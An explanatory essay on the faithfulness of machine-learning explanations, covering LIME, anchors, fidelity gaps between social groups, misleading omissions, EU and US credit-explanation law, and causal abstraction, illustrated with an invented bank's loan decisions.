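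If an output above 0.5 counts as approval, the two-feature surrogate fitted close to Dana is right for her and for the four applicants who differ from her in one respect. Over all 16 applicants it is right for only nine, because it ignores debt. The income rule is right for 15 of the 16, but its one error is among Dana and those four applicants, because it predicts that Dana would still be refused at a new address.

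Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained models to classify reviews of books and DVDs, limited each model to ten features per review, and found that LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This tested faithfulness, since they knew which features each model used, but the conditions were easy because one of the two kinds of model was linear, like the surrogate.

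In another experiment, LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions. After they also saw LIME's explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. A rough surrogate can evidently expose a serious fault, at least to people with some training.

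LIME fails when the features it uses can't describe what the model responds to, or when a straight line doesn't fit the model's behavior near the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which can't be explained by listing the patches of the image that mattered. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) replaces the straight line with one that can bend, and reduces the typical error by an average of 32% compared with other local methods. But a line that bends is harder to describe to a lay user, because the effect of a feature is no longer a single number.

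### Fidelity can differ between groups

A surrogate with high average fidelity can still work badly for a particular group. Among existing customers with low debt and no high income, each of the bank's two candidate rules is right only half the time. The rules also err in different areas. The income rule is right for all eight applicants in the listed areas and seven of the eight outside them, while the customer rule is right for seven of the eight in the listed areas and all eight outside them. The bank's choice between these equally faithful rules therefore determines which neighbourhoods get the wrong explanation.

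In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such gaps on four real datasets. They trained neural networks and simpler statistical models, explained the models' predictions with four methods, and compared fidelity between social groups. For the neural networks, the last two columns below show how many percentage points the worst-served group's fidelity fell below the average.

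| What the model predicts | Records | Groups compared | LIME | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 48,842 | Sex | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Whether a law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 11.5 |
| Whether a patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | Sex | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Whether a defendant reoffends | 6,150 | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

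Fidelity differed widely between groups of law students but only slightly between groups of patients or defendants, so a surrogate isn't always much less faithful for some groups than for others. The large gaps weren't visible in LIME's average fidelity, which was above 85% on every dataset. When the model was a logistic regression, which is close to linear, LIME's largest gap was only 2 points.

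The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity was 20.6 points lower for one sex than for the other, but only 6.9 points below the average. These figures can both be correct only if the sex with lower fidelity made up about two thirds of the people, because a larger group pulls the average closer to its own score.

Shorter explanations increased the gaps in some tests. SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features, had no gaps when it used every feature, because it then reproduces the model's output by construction. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer features on the hospital data, gaps appeared, and LIME's gaps also grew. An explanation simpler than the model will always have some error, but that error is not necessarily spread evenly.

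Giving more weight to the cases that a first surrogate got wrong reduced LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets. For decision trees, balancing the training data so that every group was the same size didn't help consistently, and in one case it made the gap much larger.

How much harm the gaps do is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who uses a model's predictions and explanations to choose law students, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. They estimate that the gaps could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, because they based the simulated officer's behavior on studies of people doing a different task.

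Other work suggests the problem isn't confined to these four datasets. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tested six explanation methods on three datasets and also found that quality could differ between groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) studied language-processing models using pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words such as "she" and "he", and reported disparities in how faithful and complex the explanations were.

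Equal fidelity across groups wouldn't settle whether explanations are fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that recorded data can't establish fairness without assumptions about cause and effect. They also want every group to be equally able to understand explanations and act on them. A fidelity gap is much easier to check, since the bank needs only the model's decisions, the surrogate's decisions and each applicant's group.

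### High fidelity with the important features missing

A surrogate can match a model for every group and still use different features. Suppose every applicant in the listed areas rents their home and everyone else owns theirs. A surrogate could then replace "lives outside the listed areas" with "owns a home" and match every decision the bank makes. A reader would wrongly conclude that the bank uses home ownership and ignores addresses.

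Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that this can happen even at perfect fidelity, using two features that always take the same value. They also tested how readers respond, using data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in American state courts, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which features a model should and shouldn't use. The students were clearest about leaving out race and gender, and the features they most often wanted to include were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

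The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two popular features. The model was a readable set of rules, so they could show it in full to one group of participants and find out whether people trusted it when they knew how it worked. Three other groups each saw a different surrogate. Forty-one of the original 47 participants took part, and each said whether they trusted the underlying model enough to deploy it.

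| What participants saw | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two popular features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the two popular features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The three surrogates had nearly the same fidelity, so fidelity can't account for the difference in trust. In their written reasons, participants referred mainly to whether race and gender appeared. Each percentage is based on only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, though the difference between roughly 10% and at least 70% is less likely to be.

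All the participants had read that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, so omitting race from a surrogate was not a false claim about race. But most participants shown a surrogate without race or gender were willing to deploy the model, so the warning was evidently not enough to prevent a false impression.

Letting readers ask questions may work better. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six participants an interactive tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one participant trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how well this works, and readers have to know which questions to ask.

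Surrogates can miss the important features without anybody intending it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines studying an open language model to explain a closed one, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Two models could make the same predictions but differ in how much each part of the input contributed to those predictions. The paper advises researchers to check a surrogate on the kind of claim they want to make. Matching answers, for example, aren't enough to support a claim about which words influenced the closed model.

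The few cases a surrogate gets wrong may be the ones that justify using a complex model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict quantities. Some surrogates matched the network closely but predicted real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. These surrogates had missed the part of the network's behaviour that made it better than a simple model.

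Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) note in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that explanation methods can also be manipulated. A good fidelity score from a model's owner therefore doesn't rule out a misleading explanation.

### What a guarantee of fidelity covers

A builder can require a surrogate to agree with the model on every possible input or only on a sample. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes both approaches and options in between, such as requiring agreement only in a region of interest. A short surrogate usually can't be guaranteed to agree with the model on every input, so recent work gives guarantees about the cases around a single decision.

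In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use a measure called relevance error, which is the chance that another applicant who shares the facts cited in an explanation gets a different decision. If the bank tells Dana that it refused her because her income isn't high, although her debt is low, four possible applicants share those facts. The model approves one of them, so the relevance error is 25% if all four are counted equally. If the bank instead cites her income and her address, the error is zero, because the model rejects everyone in a listed area who doesn't have a high income.

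Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is too hard for any practical exact method when the model is a large neural network. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise a fidelity loss instead and prove that

> relevance error ≤ (1 + e⁻ˢ)ᵏ × fidelity error

where k is the number of features in the explanation and s sets how closely the test cases cluster around the explained case. The proof relies on the fact that many nearby cases share all k features with the explained case. With k = 5 and s = 2, at least 53% of them do. Even if every error fell within that 53%, the error rate there could be no more than about 1.9 times the overall rate, so a fidelity error of 4% guarantees a relevance error below 8%.

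They also require the surrogate to match the model's output exactly for the case it explains, which LIME doesn't. The two-feature surrogate for Dana that counted all applicants equally gives her 0.44, almost halfway to approval, when the model gives her 0. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error in their experiments, which they attribute to its not having to match the explained case. So LIME can lower its average error by being less accurate for the person who asked for the explanation.

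For an explanation that uses 5 of 100 features, the guarantee requires about 2.9 million queries to the model to estimate the fidelity error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, although Koriche and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. The proof also assumes test cases in which each feature varies independently of the others. Among real applicants, income and address tend to be related, so the guarantee covers a population that may differ from the bank's customers.

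An outsider has a harder time checking local explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who sees only a list of cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation of it. To test Dana's explanation, the auditor needs other applicants from the region it covers. If only one applicant in a million falls in that region, the auditor will need about a million cases to find one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that these regions are often extremely small when a model uses many features, which makes the check practically impossible without more access to the model.

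High fidelity is also easy to achieve over a small region. An explanation that covers only Dana has perfect fidelity if it repeats the model's decision, but she learns nothing new from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore measure the region's size separately from the error within it.

### What to report with a fidelity score

A fidelity score can be the share of matching outputs, but some papers use other measures, so readers need to know which one a score reports. For numerical outputs, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the model's average output. *ExplainReduce* (2025) calls an average error "fidelity", so lower is better.

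A rule's fidelity also depends on which inputs are counted and how often each occurs. The two rules tied when every possible applicant counted once, but their scores can differ for the people who apply. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them are existing customers with low debt and no high income, and 150 of those 200 live in the listed areas. The income rule is wrong about the 50 who live elsewhere, so its fidelity is 95%. The customer rule is wrong about the 150 in the listed areas, so its fidelity is 85%.

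If one outcome is much more common than the other, a useless surrogate can have high fidelity. If a bank turns down 95% of applicants, a surrogate that predicts rejection for everyone has a fidelity of 95%, but it is wrong about every applicant the bank approves. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating fidelity separately for each outcome in such cases. The results of Balagopalan and colleagues are a good reason to calculate it separately for each social group too.

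Average fidelity can be the same for a method that is mediocre for everyone and one that is excellent for most people and terrible for a few. For a yes/no model, fidelity for the worst-served group is a more useful measure of the worst case than the result on the single worst input. For local explanations, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest choosing the largest acceptable error and reporting the share of people whose explanations have a larger one.

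The bank could report that the income rule matches the model for 15 of the 16 possible applicants. The rule matches for all eight applicants in the listed areas and seven of the eight outside them, but for only one of the two existing customers with low debt and no high income. Even this breakdown wouldn't reveal that the model uses addresses. To find that out, the bank would have to compare the eight pairs of applicants who differ only in address. The model treats the two applicants differently in one pair, while the income rule treats them the same in all eight.

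## Giving only some of the reasons

A surrogate has to predict every case, so its predictions are guesses wherever it lacks detail. A bank can avoid guessing by sending an applicant a letter that gives a few facts about her own case and leaves out the rest. She can still come away with a false belief about the decision, even if every sentence in the letter is true.

### Reasons that settle a decision

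A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's output whatever the other inputs are. For a model f and a case x, the set is sufficient if f(z) = f(x) for every possible case z that shares those facts. The full list of inputs always meets this test, so the useful sufficient reasons are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if they lose any fact.

Omar's high debt is a sufficient reason by itself, because the invented bank's model rejects all eight possible applicants with high debt. Dana has low debt and is an existing customer, but she doesn't have a high income and she lives in a listed area. Neither her income nor her address is enough alone, because the model approves a customer with the same debt and income who lives elsewhere, and it approves people in listed areas who have low debt and a high income. Together, the two facts guarantee rejection,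 and they are Dana's only minimal sufficient reason.

### Anchors

Anyone can check a sufficient reason against 16 cases, but a large model has far too many possible cases to check. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, the successor to their work on LIME, therefore look for reasons that are almost always sufficient. An anchor is a rule A, made up of conditions that the explained case x meets. Two quantities describe it:

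> prec(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0], averaged over cases z that meet A
>
> cov(A) = E[A(z)], averaged over all cases z

A(z) is 1 if the case z meets every condition in the rule and 0 otherwise. Precision is therefore the share of matching cases that get the same output as x, which is one minus the relevance error that Koriche and colleagues use. Coverage is the share of all cases that match the rule. Both depend on which cases count and how often each occurs. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among anchors, they prefer the one with the largest coverage.

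If all 16 possible applicants count equally, the candidates for Omar and Dana score as follows.

| Reason for the refusal | Applicant | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | Omar | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| No high income | Dana | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Listed area | Dana | 6 of 8 (75%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| No high income and listed area | Dana | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

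For a large model, the method estimates precision from samples. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to everybody, and adds one condition at a time. In each round it keeps the ten most precise candidates and uses most of its queries on those that are hardest to tell apart. It accepts a rule once the samples give enough statistical confidence that the precision is above τ. Each explanation in the paper took a few seconds to a few minutes.

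Some anchors are very short. For a model trained on loans from the Lending Club website, a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict that the loan would go bad. In the middle range, the score alone was not enough, and one anchor for a good loan required both a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users who applied explanations to new cases, using three datasets and three types of model. Anchors were right in 93% to 99.7% of the cases they covered, but they covered only 1% to 29% of cases on average. Users who applied LIME's weights to every new case were right 66% to 81% of the time. This comparison disadvantages LIME, which describes the model only near one case. When the researchers restricted LIME to predictions confident enough to be right as often as the anchors,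 neither method consistently covered more cases.

They then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students could answer "I don't know" instead of predicting a model's output. On data about people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43% of cases and got all of them right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of cases and got 68% of those predictions right. But after a second explanation, students using anchors got 87% of their predictions right on the same data, compared with 90% for those using LIME. Still, the first result shows why leaving out some reasons can be attractive when readers know that a rule covers only the cases that meet its conditions, which a rejected borrower without such training may not know.

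### How long a sufficient reason gets

Anchors can become long when a case lies close to the boundary between two outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man described by 12 facts, whom a model rated 57% likely to earn more than $50,000. Almost any change to his details would have changed the prediction, so his anchor needed nine conditions. A reader learns little from this anchor except that the decision was close.

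The worst case is again a model with no pattern. If coin flips had set the outputs of a model with thirty yes/no inputs, the shortest exact sufficient reason for a typical case would include 26 or 27 of the inputs. A reason that left out five inputs would have to cover 32 combinations, all with the same output. The chance that the other 31 match the explained case is about one in two billion, and there are only 142,506 ways to choose the five inputs, so such a reason is very unlikely to exist. Tolerating a 5% error allows one mismatch among the 32, which raises the chance to about one in 67 million, still too low to make such a reason likely.

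Tolerating error saves far more when the model has a simple structure. Suppose a lender checks for thirty warning signs and refuses anyone who has at least 15. If each sign that the explanation leaves out is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others, the length of the shortest reason for a refusal depends on the required precision like this:

| Precision required | Warning signs the reason must name |
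|---|---|
| 100% | 15 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 95% | 7 |

Accepting a 5% error shortens the explanation by more than half, although seven reasons are still a lot for a letter. Trained models presumably lie between these two extremes. In the study with students, the anchors had one to five conditions, which is encouraging, but the study covered only a few models. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warns that the search may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too strict or the model's behaviour too complex. A rule that describes the case completely is always precise enough in principle, but it applies to almost nobody else.

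The tolerated error can also leave out the fact that an applicant most needs. Suppose that among the bank's real applicants without a high income, only one in fifty is an existing customer with low debt who lives outside the listed areas. The model rejects the other 49, so "no high income" has a precision of 98%. The method chooses this rule because it passes the 95% threshold and covers more people than the rule that also mentions Dana's address. The bank would then tell Dana only about her income, even though a different address would have got her the loan. Precision is based on the outcomes of everyone without a high income, and most of them have high debt or aren't customers, so it reveals little about what would have helped her.

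### How a true reason misleads

"Your income is too low" is true of Dana in the sense that a higher income would have reversed the refusal. But her income and debt weren't sufficient for the refusal, because the bank lends to a customer with the same income and debt at another address. The explanation leaves out that a different address would also have reversed the refusal.

The harm comes from what listeners assume a speaker would have mentioned. A traveller who asks how to reach an island today and hears "There's a ferry at six" will conclude that no ferry leaves earlier. If there is one at noon, the answer was true, but the traveller waits six extra hours. The philosopher Paul Grice called such unstated conclusions conversational implicatures. They depend on the listener assuming that the speaker is trying to help and knows the relevant facts. Dana can likewise conclude that her address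 didn't matter, because she assumes the bank knows why it refused her and would have mentioned her address if it had mattered.

That reasoning is sensible when a helpful loan officer has chosen the reasons, but not when software has chosen them for brevity or the bank has something to hide. Martens and colleagues describe a "cherry-picked" explanation that tells a woman she would have got a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan amount. The lender deliberately leaves out that she would also have got it if she were a man. The reasons she is given may be accurate, but she can't object to discrimination she doesn't know about.

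Dana, similarly, may spend a year trying to earn more and never ask whether the list of postcodes is fair. A warning that the explanation is incomplete may not prevent this, since most of Lakkaraju and Bastani's participants trusted surrogates that left out race despite a warning about what the explanations could show. "One reason is your income" at least implies that there are others. "Your income is too low for an applicant at your address" is better because it includes both facts, and it is only six words longer than the misleading version.

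Omar's explanation, "Your debt is too high", is true and sufficient, but he could misread it as a promise that he will get the loan if he pays off the debt. Of the eight possible applicants with high debt, five would get the loan after paying it off and three would not. If Omar does not have a high income and lives in a listed area, he is one of the three, and the bank should tell him so before he uses his savings to pay off the debt.

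*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) treats omission as one way to deceive people about a model. A company might leave gender or race out of its explanations to avoid legal trouble or damage to its reputation. The paper also describes a less harmful omission. Gender may influence a hiring model in general, but a particular candidate's qualifications and social skills may be enough for the job regardless of gender. An explanation that cites only those strengths gives a sufficient reason for hiring that person, although it would be a poor guide to the model as a whole.

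Schneider and colleagues prove that an omission is detectable if two cases differ only in the omitted feature and get different decisions. Dana and an otherwise identical customer outside the listed areas are such a pair. The proof is easy to turn into a test, but the test requires finding such a pair, and real data may not contain one. Collecting more cases makes finding one more likely. Dana has only her own letter, so she depends on the bank's honesty or on rules about what the letter must contain.

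### What European law requires

The leading European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The company that made the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

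The case depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the woman's value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of other people's scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation.

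The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. It ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do if they don't understand the explanation. The ruling doesn't forbid a company from sending the formula as well, but the company has the same duty to explain however complex its model is.

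European law therefore requires simplification, but the Court limited what a company may leave out. The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the system used. For credit profiles, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in the data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what the model would have done with a different input.

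A letter that mentioned only Dana's income would probably fail, since she couldn't learn from it that the model had used her address. A letter that gave both counterfactuals would be short and meet the Court's purpose. With a model that has hundreds of inputs, thousands of different combinations of changes might reverse a refusal, and the judgment doesn't set out how a lender should choose among them.

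Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal either. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. The Court found that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role in it and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a loan officer's decision that relies on a model's score. Like the judgment, it doesn't specify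 which elements are the main ones. Whether Article 86 binds lenders yet depends on the Act's timetable for high-risk systems. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and Dana could rely on the GDPR because her refusal was automatic.

### How many reasons an American lender must give

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Cohen, in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, quotes the requirement that the reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender can't just tell the applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

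The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, publishes an official interpretation of it, *Comment for 1002.9*. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. If one factor triggers automatic refusal, as high debt does for Omar, the lender must name it.

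The lender must also give the real reason even when it looks strange, such as the age of the applicant's car. This favours faithfulness over plausibility, so the bank could not blame unstable employment if it rejected Dana because of her address. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. A letter could therefore list "income" and "postcode area" but, unlike a counterfactual, leave Dana unsure whether she has to change both or only one.

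Much depends on which reasons count as principal. For credit scores, the CFPB accepts several ways of choosing them. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. The two can give different answers. Suppose another lender uses a points system, with these results for Dana:

| | Income points | Address points |
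|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 5 |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 25 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 14 | 12 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, Dana falls short by 15 points on income and 5 on address, so income is the top reason. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 4 on income and 7 on address, so address is the top reason. A lender that gave only the top reason could therefore send her either letter, depending on which comparison it used. Giving both reasons would avoid this problem and stay well within the suggested four. With the thirty warning signs, though, even a reason that allows for a 5% error contains more than four signs.

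The rule on reasons still applies after recent changes to American credit regulation. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars about credit refusals that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. One dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. In the other, the CFPB had warned lenders that use AI not to rely on its sample checklist of reasons if the listed reasons don't accurately identify the principal ones. The withdrawal removed that explicit warning, but the official interpretation still requires accurate reasons. The agency also amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a blog on financial regulation, lists the amendment's subjects as unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

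A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will leave banks much less room to choose what they disclose. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), they will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. Dana would then see that the data included her address, which a selective letter could have omitted. If the model used several hundred facts, however, the address would be one line in a long list, and she would still need someone to tell her that it had mattered.

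## Describing the model at a higher level

An explanation can describe a model in larger units that each cover many details, instead of listing the model's inputs. For example, someone explaining why a kettle boiled mentions the water's temperature, not the speeds of its molecules. This explanation leaves out almost everything about individual molecules, but it is true, and it lets people predict what would happen if they turned down the heat. If a large model had a similar summary, a lay user could read a short explanation without being misled.

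*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) sets out when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a neural network. People must be able to follow the description, and researchers need a way to check that it is accurate and not merely plausible.

### Two routes to the same result

A causal abstraction connects two descriptions of one system. The detailed description, L, contains every value the model stores and how each depends on the others. The summary, H, has only a few variables. A map τ translates a state of L into a state of H, and a second map ω translates a change made to L into the matching change to H. The summary is exact if

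> τ(L after change i) = H after change ω(i)

for every change i that has a counterpart in H.

A researcher can therefore find out what a change does either by making it in the detailed model, running the model and translating the result, or by translating the change first and working out its effect in the summary. Both methods must give the same answer. This requirement doesn't apply to changes that have no counterpart in the summary, such as speeding up one molecule in a kettle.

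Geiger and colleagues show that when each summary variable has its own separate group of low-level variables, three operations are enough to build the translation: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of the same variable. Merging values can make an explanation more accurate about what mattered. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Saying that it pecked because the target was red is less detailed but more accurate about the cause.

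### Looking for R in the bank's program

The invented bank approves people with low debt who either have a high income or are existing customers outside the listed areas. Let R stand for everything after "who". The rule becomes:

> Approve if debt is low AND R holds.

As a claim about outputs, this can't be wrong, because R only abbreviates part of the rule. It is more informative to claim that the bank's program works out R as a step on the way to its decision. That claim could be false. Suppose the program fills in two memory cells, each with a yes or a no:

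- Cell 1: existing customer AND outside the listed areas
- Cell 2: high income OR cell 1
- Output: low debt AND cell 2

The translation ignores cell 1 and takes the value of R from cell 2. Dana's cell 2 contains "no". If a researcher changes it to "yes" and lets the program finish, the program approves her. The summary also approves her, since her debt is low and R is now true. The program and the summary give the same result for every applicant with either value in cell 2, so the summary is exact.

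Another program could make the same 16 decisions differently:

- Cell A: low debt AND high income
- Cell B: low debt AND existing customer AND outside the listed areas
- Output: cell A OR cell B

This two-path program never computes R. If an applicant has high debt, both cells contain "no" whether or not R holds, so the same contents would have to represent both values of R. Geiger and colleagues note that an abstraction fails in that situation.

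In a large network, researchers can't see this by reading the program, so they use interchange interventions. They run the model on one input, the base, and on another, the source. They then copy some internal values from the source run into the base run and check the output. If the copied values carry R, the output should match the summary's prediction for the base's debt and the source's R. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the model and the summary give the same output.

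When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score measures fidelity, the ordinary agreement between outputs. Swaps between different inputs test what happens inside the model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the score as a graded measure of faithfulness.

The 16 possible applicants make 256 pairs of base and source.

| Program | Values copied from the source | Swaps that match the summary |
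|---|---|---|
| Computes R | Cell 2 | 256 (100%) |
| Two-path | Cells A and B | 176 (69%) |
| Two-path | Cell A only | 176 (69%) |
| Two-path | Cell B only | 184 (72%) |
| Two-path | Nothing | 196 (77%) |

Both programs have perfect fidelity to the bank's rule, but swapping cells distinguishes them. As the last row shows, copying nothing matches the summary 77% of the time, because many swaps wouldn't have changed the decision anyway. A score of 72% in this test is therefore worse than leaving the program alone.

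### The right structure with the wrong name

Dana can't use the rule "Approve if debt is low and R holds" until somebody tells her what R is. Suppose the bank calls R "ability to repay" and writes, "Your debt is low, but you did not meet our standard for ability to repay."

The name doesn't affect the test, so the program that computes R still scores 100%. But the letter is misleading. A customer with the same finances as Dana who lives outside the listed areas meets the standard for "ability to repay", so Dana could meet it just by moving house. She will conclude that the bank found her finances too weak, and she has no reason to ask about postcodes because the name doesn't mention them.

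The bank might reply that people in the listed areas default more often, but only its repayment records could show that, not the program.

Larger units make an explanation shorter only if the reader already has a word that fits them. "Temperature" is such a word, but there may be no ordinary word for a combination of features that a model has learned to treat alike. An accurate name for one such combination would be something like "our income or customer-and-address condition", which is nearly as long as the definition.

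Even if R is accurately named, Dana would need to know its definition to learn that she could make R true either by earning more or by moving.

### Summaries that are nearly right

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. One of their examples is a model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. It replaces a map of wind speeds with one variable and a map of sea temperatures with another. Many different wind maps correspond to the same value of the wind variable, and the model predicts the temperatures only roughly.

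They measure the error by comparing the two routes:

> error = the largest distance between τ(L after change i) and H after change ω(i)

The error is the largest distance across all allowed changes and background conditions, with the background conditions matched in whichever way makes that distance smallest. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact.

The distance between a summary and the model depends on how someone chooses to weight different mistakes. Beckers and colleagues imagine two researchers studying the same people. One gives mistakes about gender no weight, while the other cares about gender but not height, so they could give the same summary quite different scores. Similarly, a bank that gave no weight to mistakes about addresses could report a tiny error for a summary that gets every address wrong.

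Averaging a summary's errors gives a different result from taking the worst one. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the detailed model adds two whole numbers and the summary adds only multiples of ten. Suppose the summary rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, and its total is compared with the true total rounded down the same way. The summary's total is ten too low whenever the two last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error across all pairs is 4.5, while the worst is 10.

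An approximate summary can combine omission with distortion. Beckers and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as the result of first assuming, falsely, that molecules collide without friction, and then replacing their individual energies with a temperature, which only leaves out detail. The order of distortion and omission matters when estimating the error. If a researcher makes an exact summary and then alters it slightly, the error is no bigger than the alteration. But if the researcher alters the detailed model first, summarising it can make the error bigger. For example, an error of a hundredth of a point in a lender's score can turn an approval into a rejection if the applicant is close to the cut-off.

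According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), research on the inner workings of large language models can be seen as aiming for approximate abstraction, a higher-level summary of the model that contains some errors. The usefulness of such a summary then depends on which inputs it gets wrong, and these may be inputs that nobody has tried.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

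Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small language models to complete sequences of nested brackets, using 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket correctly, a model has to find the matching opening bracket, which may be far back in the sequence.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier positions in the sequence. Each position has internal vectors (lists of numbers) that determine which earlier positions it uses. Researchers often reduce such vectors to a few dimensions to plot and interpret them. Friedman and colleagues did this too, but also ran the model with the reduced vectors to see whether it still behaved like the original.

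On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model needed only four dimensions to make almost the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

A different simplification made the model draw on only the highest-scoring position instead of a weighted mixture. It matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but on brackets nested more deeply than in training it erred in the other direction, doing slightly better than the original, which got about 75% right. So a summary can match the model on some new inputs but not others, and it can make the model look better than it is.

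Slightly larger models, trained to predict the next character of Java code, showed a similar gap on other programming languages. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for repeating a name used earlier than for spaces and common keywords. In one case, simplifying one of the model's attention heads cut agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and 61% for an unfamiliar language. But Java code with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, so unfamiliar inputs don't always produce one.

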